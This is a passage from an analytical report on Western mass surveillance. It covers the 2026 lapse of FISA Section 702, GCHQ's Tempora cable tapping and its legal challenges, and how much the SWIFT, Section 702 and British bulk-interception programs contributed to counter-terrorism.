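| 2025 | 7,413 |

The first two figures appear in The Record's *FBI searched Section 702 database half as much in 2023*, and the last two in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A law Congress passed in April 2024 helps explain the change. FBI staff now need approval before they search for an American, and the Justice Department audits every such search. PCLOB concluded that the reforms seem to be working, but warned that some agents may be avoiding useful searches because of the paperwork or because they fear being punished for a mistake. But searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

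PCLOB's favourable conclusions deserve some caution. The board had only one member left when its staff published them, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who said it was no longer independent. The counts are more reliable because they match the figures the FBI and ODNI published.

### The lapse of June 2026

On June 11, 2026, the House of Representatives rejected a short extension of Section 702 by 198 votes to 218, and the law expired the next day. Some Republicans objected to warrantless searches. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that Democrats who normally supported the program also turned against the extension after President Trump picked Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence.

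Lawmakers did not agree on what would happen next. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that nobody had tested in court whether collection could continue under an earlier approval. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that companies would lose their legal protection and stop cooperating.

The law's text is fairly reassuring for the government on both points. According to the Congressional Research Service, existing court orders and directives stay in force until they expire, and the companies' protection continues with them. The surveillance court can still punish a company that disobeys.

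The Protect America Act, which had similar wording about directives already in force, expired in February 2008 while Yahoo was fighting a directive issued under it. The surveillance court decided that it could still enforce the directive, and Yahoo complied after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Himes was right that the current wording was untested, but given this close precedent, a company that refused to comply would probably have had a weak case.

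The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026, in an order that is still secret. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. So the government kept its power to compel companies for about nine months after losing the vote, and could have kept it for almost a year if the court had approved the certifications just before the law expired. It is less clear whether the government can serve a directive on a company that did not already have one in June.

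The expiry of the court's approval would matter much more than the lapse itself. The government would generally have to go back to individual court orders, which could not replace the program at anything like its present size. Bates mentioned in 2011 that the court had granted hundreds of applications for individual surveillance and searches since 2008, whereas Section 702 now has hundreds of thousands of targets. Many of those targets might also not qualify for individual orders, because a person can know something useful without being an agent of a foreign power.

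The NSA would still have other ways to collect some of the same messages. In June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to identify other ways to monitor its targets and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could direct the NSA to intercept more traffic abroad. That would be a poor substitute for making Google hand over readable messages, because much of that traffic would be encrypted.

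The NSA could also keep using some of what it had already collected. Under the rules that Bates reviewed, it could keep most messages for five years after the certification they were collected under expired. If the same period applies to the 2026 certifications, messages the NSA collects this winter could stay in its databases until March 2032.

The government can compel access to an American hub only while Congress and the court keep renewing that power, though the transition rules may delay the loss of access. The Treasury had no such transition period after the European Parliament's veto in 2010. A company's access to its own users' messages doesn't depend on votes like these, so Google will still be able to read the Gmail messages it stores if the NSA loses the power to demand them.

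The administration has been trying to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore it, and the government says more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on the program. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to add the renewal to the annual defense bill, because the new Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702. Advocacy groups oppose the plan (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, 2026), and more than 25 of them signed a letter asking for a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. That requirement would still let the NSA search for foreigners like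 the dealer in Istanbul as it does now.

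## Tempora and British interception of undersea cables

With Tempora, GCHQ stored traffic before its analysts decided what to look for, whereas under Section 702 the NSA has to choose a selector before it can collect anything.

### Why GCHQ could reach so much traffic

Britain lies between North America and continental Europe, and many Atlantic cables come ashore there. An email from Chicago to Warsaw may pass through Cornwall even if neither the sender nor the recipient has any connection with Britain. Responding to the Guardian's first reports on Tempora in June 2013, Human Rights Watch drew attention to traffic from North America, some of which was only passing through Britain to other countries.

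Companies run the cables, so GCHQ also needed their cooperation. The law at the time let the Foreign Secretary sign a warrant for GCHQ to intercept the international communications carried by a named company. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Privacy and Security* (2015), GCHQ held 18 of these warrants in December 2014, and one more for interception it carried out itself. The committee oversees the intelligence agencies and can see classified material, but its published report does not name the companies. The Guardian had already identified BT and Vodafone as two that were helping GCHQ, according to EFF's *Guardian Reveals Telcos Involved in GCHQ and NSA Spying* (2013).

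The committee found that 40% of the links GCHQ could access in 2014 entered or left the United Kingdom, while 60% were entirely overseas. Schneier, in *GCHQ Intercept Sites in Oman*, quotes a report in the Register that GCHQ tapped cables running through the Strait of Hormuz from a base at Seeb, on the Omani coast. The agency reportedly got access there through secret agreements with BT and Vodafone. Farrell and Newman's condition that a state needs jurisdiction over the hub still seems to hold, but here jurisdiction over the companies may have mattered more than geography.

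### From the cable to the analyst

A cable contains several optical fibres, each carrying many separate channels of light called bearers. GCHQ told the committee about one transatlantic cable in which eight fibres carried 47 bearers of 10 gigabits per second each. The agency sampled traffic on the bearers for a few seconds or minutes at a time to decide which ones were worth tapping.

Probes on the cables copied the traffic, according to The Intercept (2015). A leaked internal page from GCHQ (2012) describes what Tempora did next. The system discarded bulky traffic of little interest, such as peer-to-peer downloads. It kept broad categories like email, web browsing, chat, social media and internet calls, which usually made up about 30% of the traffic on a bearer. GCHQ stored the full content for about three days and the metadata for up to 30 days. More than 300 GCHQ analysts and about 250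 from the NSA could search all of it. The Guardian published the same storage times and staff numbers in June 2013. The figures date from May 2012 and may have changed since.

The committee's report, and a review the following year by David Anderson, a barrister who was then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, describe two ways in which GCHQ picked messages out of the stream. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, calls one the "strong selector" process. A computer compares passing traffic with a list of known targets' selectors, keeps whatever matches, and discards the rest within a few seconds. The NSA's upstream collection works in much the same way, and some of the apparent difference between the two countries is only in vocabulary. American officials and overseers call upstream collection targeted because every selector belongs to a target, while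 British law treats the strong-selector process as bulk interception because the computer has to copy everything on the bearer to find the matches.

The process Anderson calls "complex query" is closer to bulk interception in the ordinary sense, though it runs on far fewer bearers. GCHQ uses broad rules to discard most of the traffic and collects the rest without first matching it to a target. Computers then search this material for combinations of three or four criteria and give analysts a list of results. Analysts open the items that look useful and cannot open anything that isn't on the list.

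The published reports do not name either system, but Tempora fits the complex-query process much better, since it stored traffic for days before anyone searched it. If that match is right, the committee and GCHQ described analysts' freedom to search differently. The committee wrote that analysts could not go on fishing expeditions. On its own page, GCHQ invited them to "slice and dice the data" with all the functions of XKeyscore, a search tool the NSA also uses. The rules may have become stricter between 2012 and 2014, or the page may just have been advertising the tool to colleagues who already knew the legal limits.

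### How much GCHQ tapped

The best-known numbers about Tempora are probably wrong by a wide margin. Rappler repeats the Guardian's report that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables and could process data from at least 46 of them at a time. But GCHQ's page lists 46 links of 10 gigabits per second, divided among three processing centres (16, 7 and 23). These links are bearers rather than whole cables, and together they had about the same capacity as the single transatlantic cable that GCHQ described to the committee, which carried 47 bearers.

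The figure of 200 cables is also hard to believe. There were only 263 submarine cables in the world, according to *Enemies of the Internet 2014* (2014), a report by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, so GCHQ would have had to tap more than three quarters of them. Open Rights Group's *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance* (2020), which draws on the leaked documents, gives a figure of 63 cables or landing stations. It also explains that GCHQ worked at the level of channels. In 2010 the agency could access 592 channels and send about a tenth of their capacity back for analysis.

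The committee estimated that the core of the internet had about 100,000 bearers. The 592 within GCHQ's reach were about 0.6% of these, and the 46 feeding Tempora were about 0.05%. The true shares were probably somewhat higher, because the internet had fewer bearers in 2010 and 2012 than when the committee was writing. The committee redacted its own percentages but described the share that GCHQ tapped as very small, and Anderson called it a tiny fraction. The leaks and the official accounts therefore agree that the share was small, which does not fit the claim in *Enemies of the Internet 2014* that GCHQ watched nearly a quarter of the world's communications.

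Intercepting a small share of the bearers can expose a lot of people, because GCHQ chose the ones it expected to be most useful and one person's emails, calls and browsing may travel over many bearers in a week. The committee acknowledged that the chosen bearers carried billions of communications a day from an extremely large number of people. If Tempora's 46 bearers ran at full capacity and GCHQ kept 30% of the traffic, it would have stored about 1,500 terabytes a day, or 2.7 terabytes for each analyst with access.

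### What storing the stream makes possible

Suppose police arrest a smuggler and find that he has been buying missile parts from someone at an unfamiliar email address. An agency that collects only by selector can add the address to its list and wait for the next message to cross a cable. With a store like Tempora, an analyst could look up what the seller had written in the previous three days and whom he had contacted over the past month, provided that his traffic had crossed a tapped bearer.

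The advantage is smaller if the seller uses Gmail, because Google keeps his old messages and the NSA could ask for them under PRISM. Anderson notes that the US National Academy of Sciences saw searches of data that other parties already hold as a possible substitute for an agency's own bulk collection. But that works only if some company has kept the data and a government can compel it to hand them over. It would not help much if the seller used a small Turkish provider, or if the useful evidence was a list of the websites he had visited.

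Storage also lets analysts search for someone when they have no identifier. Suppose the police know only that the seller lives in a city with 10 million internet users, uses a certain encryption program, has visited a particular manufacturer's website and writes to people in Pakistan. If one user in 100 has the program, one in 1,000 has visited the site and one in 100 writes to Pakistan, and these habits are unrelated, about one person would match all three (10,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100). Computers could hardly find him by checking each message as it passed, because he might visit the site on Monday and write to Pakistan on Wednesday, and neither act would stand out on its own.

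In practice the habits would often be related. People who work in the same trade may use the same program, visit the same sites and have customers in the same countries, so the search could return hundreds of innocent engineers. Someone would then need other evidence to tell them apart.

The government's case for bulk interception, which Anderson quotes in the chapter *Assessment*, rests on this kind of problem. Agencies often start with fragments of information about people overseas. They can't predict which route a message will take, and its packets may take different routes. Anderson, who had access to classified material, examined case studies and accepted that the power was useful. But Tempora kept content for only three days, so an analyst could find out whom the seller had written to last week but not what he had written.

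### Whether collection without reading is surveillance

The Intelligence and Security Committee argued that GCHQ was not conducting blanket interception, because it tapped only a small percentage of the world's bearers. The committee added that GCHQ filtered the traffic on those bearers and that people read very little of what it collected. The published report redacts the number of items analysts opened each day but leaves the word "thousand" after it. By comparison, trillions of communications cross the internet. GCHQ did not have enough staff to read even all the messages that matched a known target's selector, and analysts never looked at the vast majority of them.

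Campaigners drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. A statement carried by Common Dreams (2015) called the report official confirmation of mass surveillance, because GCHQ was intercepting billions of communications a day and checking them against thousands of search terms. The two sides mostly agree about what GCHQ did, but the committee stressed how few bearers GCHQ tapped and how few messages people read, while the campaigners counted the messages that computers copied and searched.

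Four groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, told the committee that collection was an intrusion even if neither a person nor a computer examined the content. Isabella Sankey of Liberty said she would oppose it even if it had prevented terrorist attacks. The committee replied that it was wrong to allow some attacks in order to protect individual privacy, and that most of the public would agree. This may be a good argument that the intrusion is worthwhile, but it doesn't refute the groups' claim that collection is intrusive.

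Anderson rejected the label "mass surveillance" because the law limits who may look at the stored data and why. But he accepted that, legally, the state interferes with someone's private life when it systematically collects and stores information about her, even if no official ever looks at it. So the campaigners were right that collection needs a justification, and the committee was entitled to argue that GCHQ had one.

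The number of messages analysts read is also a poor measure of how much GCHQ learned. The committee was surprised to find that bulk interception was valuable mainly for metadata, not the content of messages. Computers can sort and link these records without anyone opening a message. The Intercept reported that much of GCHQ's internet data went into a store called Black Hole, and that a system called KARMA POLICE was meant to build a web-browsing profile for "every visible user on the internet". The documents describe an ambition, and GCHQ could only profile people whose traffic it saw. Even so, the committee's figures are less reassuring than they first appear, because the system could have profiled far more people than analysts ever read about.

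### The law and the Strasbourg judgment

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 was the main law on interception until the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced it. It allowed bulk interception of "external" communications, those with at least one end outside the British Islands (the United kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). In October 2014 the Foreign Secretary told the committee that a Facebook post by someone in Britain counted as external because the company's server was abroad. The same applied to reading the Washington Post's website. GCHQ still needed a separate warrant to search for the communications of a particular person in Britain, but much ordinary British internet use could be collected.

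Each warrant came with a certificate that listed, in very general categories, what analysts could examine. One category covered intelligence on terrorism, including fundraising and "active sympathisers", and another covered "strategic environmental issues". The committee thought there was little need to keep such a vague document secret.

The 2016 Act kept bulk interception. A minister still signs each warrant, but a judge, known as a Judicial Commissioner, must now approve it before it takes effect. Both must consider the warrant necessary for national security and proportionate, and it must state the operational purposes for which analysts may examine the data. Analysts need a further warrant to read the messages of someone they know is in Britain. As Anderson described the bill, this protection covers the content of messages but not the metadata, where the committee had found most of the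 value.

A British judge approves each bulk warrant and its purposes but, like the American court under Section 702, does not approve which individual foreigners' messages analysts read.

Big Brother Watch and other groups had meanwhile challenged the old law in Strasbourg. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) is the judgment of its Grand Chamber, from May 25, 2021. The judges did not ban bulk interception. As Milford (2021) explains, they gave governments wide freedom to decide whether they need it and much less freedom over the safeguards, for which the court set out eight criteria. The British system failed for three reasons:

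- Nobody independent of the government authorised the warrants.
- Applications for warrants did not state the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use.
- Analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without getting internal approval first.

The court found that the system violated the right to privacy and, as Voorhoof (2021) reports, failed to protect journalists' sources.

The court took a position between the two sides in the dispute over collection. It treated bulk interception as a process that intrudes more on privacy at each stage, from the first copying to an analyst reading a message, and it required safeguards throughout. Some critics thought this gave up too much. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) reads the judgment as no longer treating access to the data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. If that reading is right,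 a government might find it easier to justify the whole process at once, without having to justify each time officials look at the data. But the stronger safeguards the court required at the later stages should limit the damage.

The judgment changed British practice less than it might have, because the 2016 Act had already dealt with the lack of independent authorisation. It is less clear that the Act fixed the problem with categories of selectors. A warrant has to list operational purposes, but the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) found that the agencies relied on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, was satisfied that this met the legal test, but a list that is nearly the same on every warrant can't do much to narrow any of them.

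Journalists are now better protected, because the Commissioner's Office must approve any search of bulk-intercepted material that aims to find confidential journalistic material or identify a journalist's sources. Parliament also amended the Act in 2024, but most of the changes the office describes concern other powers, especially those covering large datasets about individuals that agencies get from elsewhere. Telecommunications companies must now report breaches of personal data connected with interception.

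### Errors in the latest oversight report

In his report for 2025, published on October 29, 2026, Leveson disclosed that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other portable storage devices, according to *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026). Some may hold data that GCHQ obtained under the Act. The agency attributed the problem to poor record-keeping, and Leveson does not allege that an adversary has any of the devices. But campaigners had long warned about the danger of holding so much private information in one place, and GCHQ's failure to keep track of its devices makes that warning harder for it to dismiss.

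The report also describes mistakes in target discovery, the search for previously unknown suspects that Tempora was meant to support. Because GCHQ did not know that an internet application worked in an unusual way, it wrongly linked phone numbers or online accounts to terrorism. On five occasions, officers stopped and detained innocent people at ports or airports, copied the data on their devices and took their biometrics. Leveson's office concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted as soon as it found out.

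Martin does not make clear whether the data came from bulk interception or another source, such as phone companies' records. But target discovery typically relies on metadata, so these people may well have been detained without any analyst reading a message they wrote.

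## What the programs contributed to counter-terrorism

Suppose Spanish police suspect a man in Valencia of collecting money for the Islamic State, and the US Treasury finds 40 relevant payments by him in its SWIFT records. The Treasury summarises each payment as a lead and sends Spain all 40 in one report. If the police use the report and later arrest the man, officials can truthfully list the arrest as a case in which SWIFT data played a part. But if the man's own bank had already reported him, the program may have added almost nothing.

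An agency can count leads and reports without knowing what anyone did with them. Finding out whether the data played a part requires following the investigation to its end. Estimating how much difference the data made is harder still, because it requires judging what the police would have found without it. So most published figures count leads and reports, and most published cases show only that the data played a part.

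A program can also be useful without producing an arrest. If payment records clear an innocent man in a day, detectives who would have spent a month watching him can watch someone else.

### What the SWIFT figures show

Between December 2018 and November 2021, the Treasury processed 464 requests from European police and Europol. According to the European Commission, 262 of them (56%) returned at least one lead, which suggests that many of the European police's suspects use international bank transfers.

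The Treasury argues that an empty result can also help, because it may show that a suspect has stopped using banks. This is true in some cases, but a suspect who makes only ordinary euro transfers within Europe would also produce an empty result, because the Treasury does not receive data on those transfers.

The 262 responses contained 47,845 leads, or about 183 each. Each lead describes a single payment, so the count is a less reliable measure of value than it might seem. A suspect who sent his brother money once a week would generate 183 leads in three and a half years, and the police might learn the same thing from all of them.

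The number of leads has also changed too much over time to be a good measure of usefulness:

| Period | European requests | Leads returned | Leads per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three years of the agreement | 158 | 924 | 6 |
| January 2016 to November 2018 | 402 | 70,439 | 175 |
| December 2018 to November 2021 | 508 | 47,845 | 94 |

A typical request probably did not become 30 times as useful within a few years and then lose almost half of that usefulness. Part of the increase probably came from investigations of Europeans who went to fight in Syria, which often covered whole networks of people sending small sums. Analysts may also have searched more widely or changed how they counted.

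Feedback from the police would be much better evidence, but there is very little of it. During the three years, Europol passed on European governments' comments about significant leads from 15 of the 262 responses, or about 6%. That figure is a minimum, because European governments rarely tell the Treasury what became of its leads. The EU's reviewers asked for more feedback in 2019 and again in 2022.

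Court records cannot show how often the leads helped, since prosecutors may not present a lead as evidence. The Treasury told the reviewers that it does not and could not track where police have used leads to find evidence for a trial. So it probably doesn't know how often its leads change the outcome of a European investigation.

### Cases from the SWIFT program

Payment records seem especially useful just after an attack, when investigators have a name and need to know quickly who else was involved. On July 22, 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway. The European Commission's *Joint Report from the Commission and the U.S. Treasury Department* (2013) says that Europol sent the Treasury an emergency request the next day and received 35 leads within hours. The leads showed his financial dealings in nearly a dozen countries. Thirty of them concerned payments made four to eight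 years earlier, when he was setting up a company that sold fake diplomas and working with associates abroad.

The leads probably helped the investigation, because the authorities were trying to find out whether Breivik had accomplices who might attack next, and asking banks in a dozen countries would have taken much longer. The leads did nothing to prevent the attack. Treasury analysts can't search for someone until they have information connecting him to terrorism, and Breivik had also cut back his use of international banking as the attack approached.

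The Vienna case is similar but much vaguer. After a gunman killed four people there in November 2020, the Treasury provided 237 leads. The European Commission calls the program's role in the investigation important, but does not mention any accomplice or payment that the leads revealed. It also dates the attack to February 2021 in one place and February 2020 in another, which raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked the examples.

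In other cases, the police already knew about a suspect but could not find him or did not know enough about him. In 2010 SWIFT data helped to locate a man suspected of a terrorist offence who had disappeared from the EU. He had opened a bank account in a Middle Eastern country, and investigators then confirmed that he was living there. The data plausibly made a difference, because without it the police would have had to guess which government to ask, and foreign governments can take a long time to answer a legal request.

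The best evidence of this kind comes from an investigation of an EU citizen whom police suspected of raising money for the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. The leads revealed contacts the police had not known about, and the police told Europol that this information was "highly unlikely to have been discovered through other channels". The police had less reason than the Treasury to exaggerate the program's value, but they were answering a questionnaire for a report on that subject, and the published account mentions no arrest or disrupted attack. Police investigating suspected Sikh militants gave a similar answer, and their investigation had not led to charges.

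Some of the more dramatic cases look weaker on closer inspection. The European Commission and the Treasury credit the program with identifying a $100,000 payment in the 2011 plot to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington. But according to American prosecutors, the hitman the plotters thought they had hired was a US government informant, and the payment went to an account the FBI controlled. SWIFT records may have helped trace the money to its source, but the FBI already knew about the plot and the payment.

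In a French investigation that led to 29 arrests, the suspects were buying anonymous prepaid coupons in tobacco shops and converting them into cryptocurrency, a method that leaves little trace in messages between banks. The Treasury's data may have exposed some other part of the network, but the European Commission's summary says only that investigators used the data, so we can infer almost nothing from the arrests about how much the program contributed.

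### The claim of 54 disrupted events

In June 2013, shortly after Snowden's first leaks, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events in over 20 countries. Officials soon put the number at 54. That figure covered both Section 702 and a separate domestic program, under which the NSA collected call records in bulk from American phone companies.

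Officials classed 42 of the 54 cases as plots and the other 12 as support for terrorists, such as sending money. Only 13 had a connection to the United States. When Senator Patrick Leahy questioned Alexander at a hearing that October, Alexander agreed that the 54 were not all plots and conceded that the phone-records program had been decisive in only one case, or perhaps two.

The clearest of these was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group. Even this example became weaker in 2020, when a federal appeals court examined the classified file and concluded that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at Moalin's trial. The court added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, that impression was inconsistent with the file.

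The questioning weakened the claims for the phone-records program much more than those for Section 702. Alexander had said that Section 702 contributed to more than 90% of the 54 cases, and none of his concessions contradict that figure. But a contribution could range from the first warning of a bombing to one more email from a suspect the police were about to arrest.

### The privacy board's two verdicts

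The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined both programs in 2014, with access to classified material, and found that the phone-records program had shown minimal value. As Anderson recounts, the board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

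The program mostly produced more leads about the contacts of people the FBI already suspected, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and helped show that some foreign plots had no connection to the United States, which let investigators concentrate on other threats. The board accepted that this had some value but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's phone records.

Six months later, the board judged Section 702 much more favourably. SecurityWeek's *NSA Surveillance Led to 100 Arrests* quotes the board's rough count of "well over 100 arrests" for terrorism-related offences. The Washington Times (2014) reported that Section 702 supported an existing investigation in about 20 of the cases the board reviewed, and provided the first sign of a plot or an unknown suspect in about 30 others. The board also found that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism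 used information from Section 702.

These findings deserve more weight than the claim of 54 events. The board had just dismissed one NSA program as nearly useless, so it was evidently willing to disappoint the agency. But the intelligence agencies had supplied the cases, and the number of arrests does not show how many would have happened anyway. The share of reports is even weaker evidence, because an analyst may cite an intercepted email in a report that would have reached the same conclusion without it.

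The two verdicts probably differ largely because the FBI could get an American suspect's phone records from his phone company with an ordinary legal order, but could not easily get a foreign suspect's emails from Yemen or Pakistan. The NSA was also making little use of the phone records, since its analysts started their searches from only about 300 phone numbers in 2012. A huge collection can therefore add almost nothing if the useful part of it is easy to get in another way.

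### How investigations began in 225 American cases

In January 2014, New America, a think tank in Washington, examined the cases of 225 people connected to or inspired by al-Qaeda whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences since September 2001. It tried to find out how each investigation had begun. Most had started with traditional methods, such as informants and tips from families and local communities.

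The study traced 4.4% of the cases, or about 10 people, to surveillance under Section 702. The phone-records program accounted for at most 1.8%, and NSA surveillance under an unknown legal authority for another 1.3%. Together, the three account for at most 7.5% of the cases.

This is a useful check on the official claims because New America chose its cases without the agencies' help. But it relied on court files and news reports, which did not show how the investigation began in about 28% of the cases, and the government has an obvious reason to keep the NSA's role secret. If NSA surveillance had started all the unclear cases, its share would have been about 36%. The true figure is probably much closer to 7.5%, but public records are not enough to confirm this. Some of the cases with a known origin may also have had an earlier, secret origin.

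New America's result also conflicts less with the privacy board's than it seems to. The board found that only about 15 of the cases it reviewed had any connection to the United States, while about 40 were entirely abroad. New America counted only people charged in American courts, so it left out most of the cases in which Section 702 was likely to help. It also counted only how investigations began, so its percentages would not include a case in which an intercepted email turned a vague suspicion into an arrest.

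### Anderson's test of bulk interception

None of the American reviews systematically examined whether another method would have worked in each case. Anderson did this for Britain in 2016, when Parliament was considering whether to keep four bulk powers, including the interception power behind Tempora. His team included a former technology director of GCHQ, a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency and a barrister who had challenged secret evidence on behalf of suspects.

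The UK's Bulk Powers Review examined some 60 case studies from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ and questioned about 85 officials. In many of the cases, it also checked analysts' accounts against intelligence reports written during the operation. Thirteen of the case studies concerned bulk interception.

Anderson put the burden of proof on the agencies. He asked whether the power had contributed significantly to identifying, understanding or acting against a threat, and whether less intrusive methods could have achieved the same result. He did not require the power to be solely responsible, because almost every operation he had seen drew on several kinds of intelligence. This standard is sensible for a single case, but it makes it easy to credit several programs with the same success.

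Four of the cases show how he applied it:

- GCHQ learned of a planned attack on Britain and had no other leads. It used metadata to identify the planners, and the police prevented the attack. Anderson found that no alternative existed.
- After attacks in France, the agencies had to sort through about 1,600 leads and find any that pointed to another imminent attack. They could have asked foreign companies for data on each person, but some companies would have refused and others would have taken too long.
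- A group of extremists kept switching between different ways of communicating. GCHQ used bulk data to find an email address that nobody had connected to them.
- GCHQ found members of an extremist cell by analysing patterns of behaviour. Anderson was satisfied that this had averted a real threat of mass casualties, but could not publish the details.

The campaign group Liberty had argued that targeted interception would have been enough in the third case, because investigators could have started with a known extremist and worked outwards through his contacts. Anderson replied that this method finds people who use the same form of communication, whereas these suspects were changing theirs to avoid being found that way. Liberty had seen only a short public summary, which did not mention the switching. Anderson's answer seems right, but the exchange also shows that outsiders can do little to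 test such claims.

Anderson concluded that bulk interception was vital. Alternatives could sometimes work, but they were often slower, riskier, more expensive or more intrusive, and no combination of them could replace it. Across all the powers, he thought other methods could not have replicated their contribution in the great majority of the cases he examined. He reported that just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports, and more than half of those on counter-terrorism, used data from bulk interception.

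The agencies chose the cases, and GCHQ carries out so many operations that picking the best few dozen could make a mediocre program look indispensable. Anderson anticipated this problem, and wrote that a few success stories could not establish a power's overall value, however good the evidence for them. So he also asked for details of failures and for internal papers on how useful the powers were, including any that would hurt the agencies' case. The agencies gave him a large number of these papers, unredacted. Some discussed shortcomings and unsuccessful operations, and several warned that encryption was reducing the value of bulk interception. He thought papers that officials had written for their own planning were harder to dismiss as self-serving.

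This is good evidence that the agencies did not invent or exaggerate their successes, but weaker evidence of how typical those successes were. Anderson found that the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception achieved what they wanted. They told him that an analyst whose search failed would keep searching, and he had the impression that they thought the value of bulk interception was too obvious to need measuring. His review is strong evidence that bulk interception sometimes did what nothing else could, but it gives no success rate.

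Campaigners also made a different complaint. Just Security's *The UK Snooper's Charter and the Anderson Report on Bulk Powers* quotes Liberty's view that Anderson had assessed whether the powers were useful and had failed to establish that they were necessary. Privacy International's *David Anderson QC's new report is an incomplete analysis* made a similar point about the legal test, and added that usefulness alone could justify all sorts of extreme measures, including random searches. Open Rights Group's *Review of bulk surveillance powers gives one side of the argument* expressed concern that the government would use the review to end the debate. Anderson largely agreed about the law. The government had not asked him to decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion, and he wrote that passing every useful power into law would lead to a police state. The complaint is relevant to what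 Parliament should have done, but it is not evidence that the powers yielded less than he thought.

### Assessments since 2023

The American privacy board reviewed Section 702 again in 2023 and found much stronger evidence for some uses than for others. RSN's *Watchdog Urges Extending Surveillance Law With New Limits* describes a planned attack on an American facility in the Middle East in 2020. Section 702 helped identify the plotters, and the board considered it a unique method in this case because the plotters were travelling through several countries. But the Brennan Center quotes the board's finding that the FBI had "struggled" to give examples of the unique value of searching for Americans in criminal investigations. Consistent with the board's 2014 conclusions, the programs were most useful against foreigners abroad, where there were few alternatives, and least useful where the FBI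 had many other ways to investigate.

The government has since offered a better example of a search for an American. According to *FISA Section 702 Vignettes* (2024), a set of cases that the intelligence agencies published during the debate over renewing the law, the FBI disrupted a potentially imminent attack in 2023 by a suspect who had researched specific infrastructure sites in the United States. The FBI stopped him less than a month after first identifying him, and searches of Section 702 data provided important intelligence in between. Because the FBI had already identified the man when it searched for him, the data helped agents follow a suspect rather than find one. The summary leaves out what else they were doing that month, so it is hard to tell whether they would have stopped him in time without the searches.

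The 2026 report by PCLOB's staff is again favourable. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reads it as a strong case for renewing the law and notes that it also supports the value of searching the data for Americans. But the board limited the report to what had changed since 2023 and put significant additional information in a classified version. Even apart from doubts about the board's independence, the report is therefore a poor substitute for a new test like Anderson's.

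Britain has not repeated the test either. The government commissioned Anderson's *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) mainly for advice on possible changes to the law. The best public evidence on what bulk interception yields is therefore ten years old, from a time when encryption was less common.

### Why finding unknown suspects is harder

Most of the successes above started with someone the authorities already suspected, including many in which they found a person they had never heard of. In September 2009 the NSA was using Section 702 to monitor the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when a man unknown to the authorities wrote to it for help with making explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and discovered that he was planning to bomb the New York subway. British investigators had reportedly been the first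 to find the courier's address.

Without the courier, investigators would have had to pick Zazi out from everyone else in the country by his behaviour. Because terrorists are extremely rare, even a very accurate test would mostly flag innocent people.

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 500 are planning attacks. A computer program examines everyone's metadata. It correctly flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which is far better than any real program is likely to do. Now suppose an agency applies the same program to just the 200 people in contact with a known plotter, and that 10 of them are helping him:

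| | All adults | Contacts of a known plotter |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 50,000,000 | 200 |
| Actual plotters | 500 | 10 |
| Plotters flagged (99%) | 495 | 9.9 |
| Innocent people flagged (1%) | 499,995 | 1.9 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | 0.1% | 84% |

When the program searches the whole population, about one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a plotter. If checking each person took an officer one day, 2,300 officers would need about a year to check everyone flagged, and the plotters might have attacked by then. When the program searches only a known plotter's contacts, about five in six of the people it flags are plotters, and one officer could check them all in about two weeks. The program is equally accurate in both searches, but the second works because the agency already has reason to think each contact is much more likely to be involved.

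The agency could apply a second test to the 500,000 people whom the first one flagged. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 490 plotters and 5,000 innocent people would remain. A third such test would leave about 485 plotters and 50 innocent people, which is a very useful list. GCHQ's complex queries try to reduce false alarms in this way.

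Real tests rarely make independent mistakes, though. A journalist who covers Syria could fail all three because of her work, just as many innocent engineers might share the habits of the man selling missile parts. Accurate tests for terrorists are also hard to design, because there have been few terrorists to learn from and they don't all behave alike. For example, Breivik's finances looked nothing like those of an Islamic State fundraiser.

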